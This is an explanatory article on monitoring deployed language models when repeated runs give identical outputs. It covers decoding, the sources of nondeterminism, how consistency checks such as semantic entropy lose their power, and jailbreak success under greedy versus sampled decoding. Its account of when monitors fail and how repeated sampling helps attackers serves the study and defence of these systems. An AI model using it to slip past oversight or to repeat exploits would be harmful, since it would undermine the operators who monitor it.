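# Monitoring deployed language models when repeated runs give identical outputs

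## What deterministic decoding is and when repeated runs are identical

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Organisations that deploy these models usually also run monitors, which are automatic checks on the model's inputs and outputs. Consistency checks, a common type of monitor, send the same input to the model several times, compare the outputs and treat disagreement as a warning. They are based on the idea that a well-supported answer should come back every time, while an invented one should vary between runs.

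Some deployed models return the same text every time they receive the same input. Comparing runs then shows no differences, whether the answer is good or bad, so the operator has to look for evidence in the model's probabilities, its internal numbers, a second system that reads the output, or the records of many requests. Which of these the operator can use depends on why the outputs are identical and how much of the model the operator can see.

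### From scores to text

At each step the model takes the input, plus whatever text it has already produced, and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a positive number, the temperature, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the input is "The capital of Australia is" and, to keep the arithmetic small, the vocabulary has only three tokens.

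| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, this model outputs "Sydney" in about one run in four, even though "Canberra" has the highest score. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, and lowering it sharpens it. Two other settings exclude the least likely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p. With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "Melbourne" is excluded.

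Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random. Engineers also call it "temperature zero" because softmax moves all the probability onto the top token as T approaches zero. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software handles that setting by picking the most probable token directly. The model still computes a distribution under greedy decoding, with 0.665 for Canberra and 0.245 for Sydney at T = 1, but the output no longer shows it.

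Engineers usually store the logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability, because the log-probability of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The log-probability of "Canberra" is ln 0.665, or about −0.41.

### What a monitor looks for and how to score it

A monitor computes a number from information about a run and raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold. The alarm may hold back the answer or send it to a person. Operators use monitors to detect factual errors, misuse by the person who sends the request, unwanted behaviour by the model itself (such as acting outside its assigned task), and a changed model, as when a provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name. Detecting a changed model requires comparing runs over time, but a single run can in principle reveal any of the other problems.

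The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that the monitor flags, and the detection rate is the share of bad cases that it flags. Both move with the threshold, so researchers often report a measure that needs no threshold, the AUROC. It is the chance that the monitor gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S_bad > S_good) + ½ · P(S_bad = S_good)

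If a monitor gives two bad answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and three good answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one bad and one good answer. The bad answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect monitor and exactly 0.5, the value of guessing, for a monitor that gives every answer the same score, because every pair is then a tie.

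A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because bad answers are usually rare. Suppose a service produces 100,000 answers a day, 1% of them bad, and the monitor catches 80% of the bad answers but also flags 5% of the good ones. It raises 800 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is real. The false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold therefore matters at least as much in deployment as the AUROC.

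### Four routes to the same output

Greedy decoding is the best-known way to get the same output from a model on repeated runs. It does not sample tokens at random, so in theory chance cannot make one run differ from the next.

With a fixed seed, the model still samples its tokens, but repeated runs give the same draw. The seed is the starting number that determines a random number generator's whole sequence. On a busy server, many requests share the generator, so how the seed is applied matters. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes the method used in SGLang, which is one of the two main open-source programs for serving language models, along with vLLM. SGLang uses a hash function to compute a noise value for each token from the seed, adds the noise to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. Because the noise follows a Gumbel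 distribution, that token is an exact sample from the softmax probabilities. The same input and seed therefore give the same token at any temperature, while a new seed gives a fresh draw, so an operator who controls the seed can restore variation by changing it.

An answer cache stores the finished text under the input that produced it and returns that text when the same input recurs, without running the model again. Repeated runs therefore look deterministic from outside even if the model samples at a high temperature. Many providers also offer prompt caches, which store the intermediate numbers for the beginning of a prompt to avoid computing them again, but the model still generates a new answer each time.

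Repeated runs can also be identical without any special setting, if the model puts so much probability on one token at each step that sampling rarely picks another. If the top token has a probability of 0.9999 at each of 100 steps, a sampled run reproduces the most likely text 99% of the time. At 0.99 per step, it does so only 37% of the time. Short answers and fixed labels therefore often repeat under ordinary sampling, while long texts rarely do. This kind of repetition is not guaranteed, but an operator can learn something about the model's distribution from it, which is not true of repetition caused by greedy decoding or a cache.

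### Identical bits, identical text, identical meaning

"The same output" can refer to three different things. In the strictest sense, the numbers inside the computation agree to the last bit. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition of this kind. When the model and deployment configuration are fixed, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must have bitwise-identical logits at every output position that both reach. If one run stops earlier, its record must exactly match the beginning of the longer one. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet this definition while producing tokens that differ from those the model's design prescribes.

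Identical text is a weaker condition than identical logits, since two runs can differ in the last digits of their logits and still pick the same top token every time, as usually happens with greedy decoding. Identical meaning is weaker still, since paraphrases satisfy it. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) draw a similar scale from "bitwise determinism" to "semantic stability". Between the two they place "distributional reproducibility", which allows single outputs to differ as long as their frequencies stay the same across seeds, hardware and load. They consider distributional reproducibility and stable meaning better aims than bitwise determinism for a model that is probabilistic by nature.

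A consistency check compares the texts or meanings of repeated runs, so it can't detect anything when the text is constant, even if the underlying bits vary. Replay, which reruns a recorded input to find out whether the model has changed, is most sensitive when the bits are constant too.

### Why temperature zero often still varies

Anyone who sets the temperature to zero and repeatedly sends a hosted model the same prompt will probably see the text change eventually. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025.

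Differences between repeated runs start with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250, because the exact sum, 1253.4, does not fit. The result of a longer sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Horace He's group took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals.

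Rounding explains why results can differ, but not why they differ between runs. He's group showed that a popular explanation for this is mostly wrong for language models. The explanation was that graphics processors run thousands of calculations at once and add up the partial results in whatever order they finish. But multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives bit-for-bit the same result each time, and the computation that produces a model's next token normally contains no operation whose order depends on which core finishes first.

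A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch changes from run to run. The kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation, divide the work according to how many requests are in the batch. Dividing the work differently changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. In one test, the group multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied the same row as part of a batch of 2,048. The results differed by as much as 1,669, where each result was a sum of 4,096 positive and negative products with magnitudes of up to a million. Given exactly the same set of simultaneous requests, the server would return identical outputs. But users can't control what others send, so the output they see varies with the load. The same is true of servers without graphics processors.

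*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources of variation besides the number of requests. An engine processes a prompt in bulk and then generates token by token, grouping the additions differently in the two phases. A text of 150 tokens can therefore yield different bits depending on whether the engine processed all 150 at once or processed 100 and generated 50. The contents of the prompt cache shift the boundary between bulk and token-by-token processing. When several processors share a model, the method for combining their partial sums can change with the amount of data in the batch.

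A difference in the last digit changes the text only at a near-tie, a step where the two best tokens have almost equal scores. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A slight change in rounding puts "butter" ahead, greedy decoding picks it, and every later token follows from a different text. Near-ties are common enough to affect results. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang, it gave different answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

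A fixed seed offers no protection here. It repeats the noise, but if the logits underneath have moved, another token can win.

### The Thinking Machines experiment and its remedy

To measure the effect, He's group asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They ran the prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 distinct texts, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs agreed on the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference in the text did not change the meaning. The runs diverged further in the rest of the answer. When the group replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, whose result for one request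 does not depend on what else is in the batch, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

The count of 80 comes from one prompt on one model. It is a poor guide to other prompts because the count depends on how many near-ties a text contains and how much the load varies. The change from 80 to one is more important because it shows that batch effects accounted for all the variation in that test.

A batch-invariant kernel fixes the order of addition for each request. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, three operations involve long sums, and each needs its own method of fixing that order.

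Normalisation rescales a row of numbers by its average size. The usual kernel assigns each row to one processor core, which keeps the order of addition fixed. When there are fewer rows than cores, a fast kernel would split a row among several cores, which changes the order. The invariant version leaves the spare cores idle.

Matrix multiplication kernels likewise use different tile sizes and instructions for small batches, and sometimes split a sum into parts. Horace He's group compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size, which made multiplication about 20% slower than with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library.

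Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, is the hardest operation to make invariant because its sums run over a text that grows as the model writes, and they often have to be split for speed. In the standard approach, the number of pieces depends on the server's load, so 1,000 stored tokens might be split into four pieces of 250. The invariant approach fixes the size of the pieces and lets their number vary. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of load. The engine must also lay out stored and new tokens in the same way before the sum begins.

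### What it costs

Deterministic inference is slower because it doesn't use the fastest kernel for each situation. Thinking Machines Lab tested a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics processor. Generating 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel, which is about 62% longer than standard vLLM.

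Within weeks, SGLang's developers built a deterministic mode on the same kernels. They ran 50 trials per test with varying batches and found up to 18 distinct outputs for one prompt in normal mode and exactly one in deterministic mode. With the two faster of their three attention kernels, they reported an average slowdown of 34.35%, ranging from 24% to 46% across workloads. They advised using the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

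Later measurements by other groups show larger slowdowns. On models of 30 and 70 billion parameters spread over four processors, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) also reports that determinism slows vLLM by more than a factor of two. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that a single request requiring determinism pushes its whole batch through the slow kernels, which in its example cut throughput by 56% for every request in the batch. All three works propose a faster method, which gives them a reason to stress the weakness of the existing ones. Still, their figures do not necessarily conflict with SGLang's. The SGLang developers timed a small model on one processor in offline batches, while Xin and colleagues timed large models under simulated traffic,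 where combining sums across processors takes additional time.

The newer methods suggest that much of this slowdown is avoidable. One group leaves the kernels unchanged and controls the shape of the batch. *CoRun* (2026) distinguishes batch-invariant kernels from position-invariant ones, which give a request the same result anywhere in a batch of fixed shape, but not across shapes. Many fast kernels are position-invariant, so padding each batch to a repeatable shape is mostly enough to get identical results. *BlockLock*, which also fixes the shape, reports an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9% over standard vLLM in batches of four. Xin and colleagues' Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes the rule that chooses among them. When tuned to the workload, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving. These results come from the developers' own tests, and neither method was standard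 in the two open-source engines by November 2026.

### How far the remedy has spread

Qin and colleagues observe that batch-invariant kernels went from a blog post to modes in production software in under a year. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* limited the feature to NVIDIA's H100 generation and later. By late November 2026, the document covered older NVIDIA processors as well as AMD and Intel ones and listed tested models from well over a dozen families, though it still labelled the feature a beta. Huawei's Ascend chips also have a version. The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote such kernels for its whole system, from training to serving. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two attention kernels, one that keeps a sequence on a single core group and one that spreads it over several but adds in the same order, and claims negligible overhead for generation.

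Although deterministic inference is available, *LLM-42* described it in January 2026 as largely confined to debugging and verification. The uses that vLLM lists are still mostly of this kind, but they also include reinforcement learning, where the training program must reproduce the probabilities that the serving program computed. It is unknown how many user-facing services use deterministic inference.

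Switching on a deterministic mode does not guarantee identical logits. Qin and colleagues tested vLLM and SGLang by comparing complete sets of logits while varying the batch, how the prompt was divided, which tokens were read rather than generated, and the state of the cache. On Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every comparison. SGLang's mode matched with one attention kernel, but with another, only 3 of 384 pairs matched when the test compared generated tokens with the same tokens read in bulk. On Gemma3-4B, every tested configuration had mismatches in all four categories; vLLM with its FlashAttention kernel matched in 193 of 296 batch comparisons and in none of the 90 that varied how the prompt was divided. Gemma3-4B is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and a mismatch in logits may not change the text. Still, an operator who relies on exact repetition should test it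 on the model, kernel and hardware they use. Vosti, the engine that Qin and colleagues built with machine-checked proofs, passed all 5,488 of its comparisons but runs slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

### What the operator can see and set

What a monitor can detect when outputs repeat depends on the operator's access to the model, which comes in three levels. With text only, the operator sees inputs and outputs and can change only the input. With log-probabilities, the operator also sees the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, and usually to a few alternatives, so a near-tie is visible even when every run picks the same token. With weights and activations, the operator can compute any probability and read the numbers that pass through the model's layers. Providers have this access to their own models, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model.

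Large commercial providers have been removing settings that their customers could use. In the October 2026 edition of *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its two main interfaces, OpenAI warns that support for parameters differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports getting an error after setting GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1; the model accepts only the default of 1. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, customers on the forum quote a similar error for requests for log-probabilities from reasoning models, although GPT-5.1 did return some in their tests.

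Whether a model accepts a temperature setting seems to depend on how much reasoning the request calls for. According to a post in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature as long as the request leaves the reasoning effort at its default. OpenAI's guide to its newest models says customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. This suggests that Astra's customers cannot set the temperature or see log-probabilities, if the pattern from the GPT-5 series carries over.

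OpenAI's seed parameter is even more limited. It works with GPT-4.1 through the Chat Completions interface, as customers explain in *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, but is missing from Responses, the interface OpenAI recommends for new projects. Joshi and colleagues report that even where the seed works, OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" outputs. OpenAI also returns a code, the system fingerprint, that helps customers notice when the system running the model has changed.

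Anthropic has removed the sampling settings from its recent models. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 still accepted either a temperature or a top-p value, but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), an independent guide, reports that Opus 4.7 returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. It also reports that Anthropic says a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. At the reseller OpenRouter, the request goes through but the settings have no effect, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A customer who still sends a temperature of zero through OpenRouter gets no error and may continue to believe that the model decodes greedily.

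Customers of the newest hosted models often cannot request deterministic decoding. Repeated runs are reliably identical mainly when an organisation serves an open-weight model itself in a batch-invariant mode, or when any model is behind an answer cache. An operator serving its own open-weight model has full access to the weights and activations, while one using an answer cache may have only the stored text.

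## Why agreement between repeated runs stops being evidence

Agreement between runs is evidence only if the runs could have disagreed. Greedy decoding, a fixed seed or an answer cache forces them to agree, so a consistency check gives the same score whether the answer is good or bad.

### How the main checks work

Self-consistency voting suits questions with a short final answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. The operator samples the model N times, ignores the reasoning and keeps the most common answer. The share of runs that gave this answer is the confidence score. If 14 of 20 runs end in option B, the system answers B with a confidence of 0.7. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, use a related score based on how all the votes are distributed. It equals 1 when every sample picks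 the same option and falls as the votes spread out.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, handles longer texts. It splits one main answer into sentences, samples N further answers to the same prompt, and measures how well those answers support each sentence. In one version, a language model compares the sentence with each sample and gives a value x of 0 if the sample supports it, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the matter is unclear. The sentence's score is the average:

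S = (1/N) · Σₙ xₙ

Suppose a sentence in a biography gives a birth year. If one of five samples supports it, three contradict it and one is unclear, the sentence scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7, which marks it as doubtful.

Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, set out the usual procedure:

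1. Sample N answers to the same question.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own. Compare each later answer with a representative of every existing group, using a model that judges whether one text entails another.
3. Add the answer to a group only if it entails the representative and the representative entails it. Otherwise, start a new group.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares, where p(Cⱼ) is the share of answers in group j:

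SE = −Σⱼ p(Cⱼ) · log₂ p(Cⱼ)

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Canada. One set of samples is "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". These form three groups with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.5 · 1 + 0.25 · 2 + 0.25 · 2 = 1.5 bits. Another set is "Ottawa", "Ottawa is the capital" and "It's Ottawa". These all mean the same thing despite their different wording, so they form one group and the entropy is 0.

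Semantic entropy is a useful but far from perfect way to detect wrong answers. When Li and colleagues tested it with three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.657 to 0.778.

### What the checks return when outputs are identical

If a model returns the same text ten times, the most common answer gets all ten votes and the confidence is 1. In SelfCheckGPT, every sentence of the main answer appears word for word in every sample, so each inconsistency score x is 0 and so is the average. Semantic entropy puts all ten texts in one group because a text entails itself. The group's share is 1, and log₂ 1 = 0, so the entropy is 0.

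When repeated runs always give identical outputs, measures of agreement have the same values whether the model wrote "Canberra" ten times or "Sydney" ten times. Every pair of one bad and one good answer is therefore a tie, which makes the AUROC 0.5. Any threshold flags either every answer or none, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 1 or both 0.

One version of SelfCheckGPT counts how often each word occurs in the samples and scores the main answer by how rare its words are in that count. When the outputs are identical, the score still varies from one answer to the next, but only because some texts are longer or more repetitive than others, so it contains no information about disagreement between runs.

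A fixed seed or an answer cache makes repeated runs agree perfectly, just as greedy decoding does, but the repeated text can differ from the greedy output. It may be an unlucky sample, such as the "Sydney" that a model produces one time in four.

### How much ten matching answers are worth

A likelihood ratio shows how much evidence agreement provides. It divides the probability of an observation under one hypothesis by its probability under another. Consider a model that is certain of its answer and always samples the same one, and a model that is split, giving one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. Ten samples from the certain model always agree. Ten from the split model agree only if all ten land on the first answer or all ten land on the second:

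0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰ = 0.00605 + 0.00010 = 0.00615

A split model has about a 0.6% chance of giving ten matching answers, so ten matching answers are about 163 times (1/0.00615) as likely to come from the certain model. An operator who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of a split model at about 0.6%.

Under greedy decoding, the split model always gives the answer to which it assigns probability 0.6. Its ten runs agree with probability 1, as do the certain model's, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The operator should still think the two models equally likely, as before the first run, no matter how many more runs are made.

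| Number of matching runs | Sampling, certain against 60/40 | Sampling, certain against 90/10 | Deterministic decoding, any split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 11 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 163 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 20 | about 27,000 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The middle column also shows that ten matching answers are strong evidence against an even split, but they barely distinguish a model that always gives the same answer from one that gives a different answer a tenth of the time.

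The rounding differences on an ordinary server usually won't reveal a split model. At the near-tie between "eggs" and "butter", the logits differ by about 0.002. In a 60/40 split they differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, which is about 200 times as much. Disagreement between greedy runs shows that there was a near-tie somewhere in the text, but the model may still have been far from certain when the runs agree.

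### Models can repeat the same wrong answer

The ratio of 163 to 1 compares a model that is certain of its answer with one that is split between answers. A model can be certain and wrong, so even when it samples freely, agreement between runs is weaker evidence of correctness than the example suggests.

Li and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For about 12% of the hallucinations, or false answers presented as fact, all ten outputs were identical. In this test, ten identical outputs were therefore at most about 8 times (1/0.12) as likely for a correct answer as for a hallucination, even if every correct answer produced ten identical outputs.

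The same 12% of wrong answers have a semantic entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, so a threshold low enough to catch them would flag every answer. Any useful threshold misses them, so the check can detect at most 88% of wrong answers. They can at best tie with correct answers, so even if the check ranked every other wrong answer above every correct one, the AUROC could not exceed 0.88 · 1 + 0.12 · 0.5 = 0.94.

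Two papers found confident errors even on questions where the model knew the right answer. In one setting of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), about 20% of a Mistral model's hallucinations exceeded the certainty threshold, measured by token probability. The paper's examples include errors with both high probability and low semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) reports a range of 9% to 43% for this share across models, prompts and ways of measuring certainty. The range is wide partly because the share depends on the definition of "certain". *HACK* also found many correct answers with low certainty, which would cause false alarms.

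Confident errors also occur on questions where mistakes could harm patients. Wind and colleagues tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, usually drawing 20 samples per question. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm or delay. When the models worked from memory, their average confidence, measured by agreement between samples, was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on the high-risk wrong ones. Giving the models a written explanation that supported the right answer widened the gap, to 98.5% and 85.4%. A system that searched a medical reference in several steps narrowed it, to 96.8% and 93.0%.

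High-risk errors made up 12.0% of the answers from memory. Two-thirds of these errors, or 8.0% of all answers, had a confidence of at least 80%. Majority voting did little to correct these errors, changing the results by less than one percentage point, as one would expect if most samples repeat the same mistake.

### Instruction-tuned models may vary little

Most deployed models have been instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to follow requests and give answers people prefer. This can make their sampled answers more alike. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 for each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. On those questions, sampling-based checks had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance level, even though the model was sampling normally.

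Changing the sampling settings did not remove the problem. The answers formed a single group for 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, and still did for 38% at 1.5. The share depends more on how the experimenter decides that two answers match. The 40% figure comes from comparing the pairs of neighbouring words that answers share. When Liu instead compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, the share rose to 79%.

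To find out whether tuning was responsible, Liu compared models before and after it. The untuned version of Qwen3-14B gave a single group on 1.0% of questions and the tuned version on 28.5%. In another family, the share was 0.0% before tuning, 1.5% after training on example answers, and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But tuned models from other families gave a single group far less often than Qwen's, on 5.5% of questions for LLaMA-3.2-3B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for a version of Tulu-3.

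These results come from a preprint by a single independent researcher, and questions about misconceptions are especially likely to get the same wrong answer repeatedly. The results show that tuning can remove most of the variation that consistency checks need, but the effect varies too much between model families to assume that it always does. An operator can check by running a few hundred typical prompts several times each and counting how often all the answers match. When they do, token probabilities may still help. Liu cites a 13% improvement in AUROC over semantic entropy for Semantic Energy, a method that uses the logits of unanimous answers.

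Further training can also restore some variation. Li and colleagues trained models on several differently worded correct answers to each question, and on preferences for varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. After training, wrong answers were more likely to differ in meaning between samples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 0.732 to 0.839. Ordinary fine-tuning without the varied answers raised it to 0.803, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on variety. For LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning did not improve the AUROC on the same questions, but training on preferences for variety raised it from 0.778 to 0.816. The method does not help consistency checks if the deployed model decodes greedily.

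### Faults per run and faults per prompt

Re-running a prompt can detect some faults and not others. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt in 1% of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing the fault at least once in 100 runs is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634

or about 63%. Now suppose the model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others. Re-running an unaffected prompt 100 times, or a million times, will not reveal the fault. Drawing 100 different prompts at random and running each once will reveal it with the same probability of 63%, because each draw has a 1% chance of hitting an affected prompt. Reaching 95% takes 299 prompts.

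Real faults are often in between, with some prompts failing occasionally and most never failing. The table shows three distributions that each average one failure per 100 requests, and the chance for each that 100 test runs reveal at least one failure.

| Distribution of the fault | One prompt, 100 runs | 10 prompts, 10 runs each | 100 prompts, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of runs on every prompt | 63% | 63% | 63% |
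| 10% of runs on 10% of prompts | 10% | 49% | 63% |
| Every run on 1% of prompts | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Spreading a fixed number of runs over more prompts never lowers the chance of finding a fault, provided the prompts are drawn at random from real traffic. Re-running is useful for measuring how often a known prompt fails. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 samples. A settled estimate can still be wrong for rare faults. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 50 runs will show no failures, which leaves the estimate at zero.

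With deterministic decoding, the prompt determines whether the model fails. It fails on a given prompt in every run or in none, so one run shows which, and another 99 would add no evidence.

This only holds if decoding is deterministic, and a temperature of zero does not guarantee that. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures at temperature zero and treats them as a sign of non-deterministic unsafe behaviour. But a deterministic model that always fails on a few prompts would also have a failure rate above zero. To show that the behaviour varies, a test has to find individual prompts that fail in some runs and not in others.

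In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference, the label still changed between runs on 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences on the server and to inconsistent labelling by the judge. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 changes came from the judge alone. At a temperature of 1, the label changed on 13% to 24% of prompts.

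### Whether greedy tests understate risk

Safety testers often use greedy decoding because it gives one answer per prompt and scores that are easy to reproduce. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues argue that such tests create an "illusion of robustness". If a single sampled answer to a prompt is harmful with probability q, and an attacker can draw k samples and use any harmful one, the attack succeeds with probability

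r = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being harmful (q = 0.01), the chance that at least one of 16 samples (k = 16) is harmful is about 15%. A tester who checks only the greedy answer and finds it safe records a risk of zero. In one example, the greedy answer to an attack prompt was safe, but 3 of 16 sampled answers were harmful. This suggests that q is about 0.19 for that prompt, in which case another 16 samples would include a harmful answer about 97% of the time.

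The same comparison was run on sets of attack prompts, including direct requests for dangerous instructions and requests disguised as stories or role play. An attack counts as successful under greedy decoding if the single answer is harmful, and under sampling if any of the eight answers is harmful.

| Model | Success against one greedy answer | Success against any of 8 samples | Share of sampling risk that greedy testing misses |
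|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 32% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 89% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding misses the largest share of risk in the models that look safest under it. However, they attribute the results to "our simulations" in this table's caption and call them empirical elsewhere. Until someone reproduces the numbers with recorded model outputs, it is safer to treat them as an illustration of the formula than as measurements.

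The attacker also gets eight attempts under sampling but only one under greedy decoding. For LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32% success rate over eight attempts is compatible with an average risk of 4.7% per sampled answer if every prompt carries the same risk, which would be lower than the 6% for greedy decoding. The table therefore shows the effect of allowing several attempts, not that one sampled answer is more dangerous than one greedy answer.

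Larsen's measurements support the same conclusion. Full compliance with harmful requests was least common at the highest temperature, at 3.0%, though he suggests this may be because the model's answers became less coherent, not because it refused more reliably. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy run matched the verdict from repeated runs in 98.7% of cases, compared with 90.3% for a single run at a temperature of 1. One greedy run is therefore a good guide to typical greedy behaviour but no guide to rare harmful samples, which an overall verdict from five or even 20 runs can also miss.

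Whether greedy testing understates risk depends mainly on how the organisation deploys the model. If the deployed system samples, lets users regenerate answers, or draws several candidates and selects one, users can receive outputs that a greedy test never produced. Joshi and colleagues' argument then holds regardless of their numbers. If the deployed system also decodes greedily and repeatably, it gives the same output every time for the same input, so a greedy test measures the true risk for each prompt tested, and q has no effect on what users receive.

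A greedy deployment can still produce harmful output on inputs that the test did not include. A new wording changes the logits and can move a harmful continuation from second place to first. To draw level, its logit must gain only 0.405 on the leading continuation's if the two split the probability 60/40, but 2.94 if the split is 95/5. Once it is ahead, greedy decoding produces it on every run. Joshi and colleagues point out that determinism also makes an exploit reliably repeatable after an attacker has found it.

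Joshi and colleagues also tested rewording on ordinary language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, without changing the correct answers. Across four tasks, a Claude model kept 79% to 82% of its original accuracy with greedy decoding and 85% to 91% with a majority vote over ten samples. If these figures are reliable, small changes in wording often change a greedy answer. A safety test for a greedy deployment should therefore include many wordings of each request, because repeating one wording adds no information.

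Larsen found unstable labels in 89% of the 112 requests he classed as related to copyright, but in none of the 15 about self-harm. These results suggest concentrating tests on topics such as copyright, where labels are often unstable. Models are probably more sensitive to wording on such requests too, although Larsen varied only the seed and temperature.

### The case for deterministic decoding

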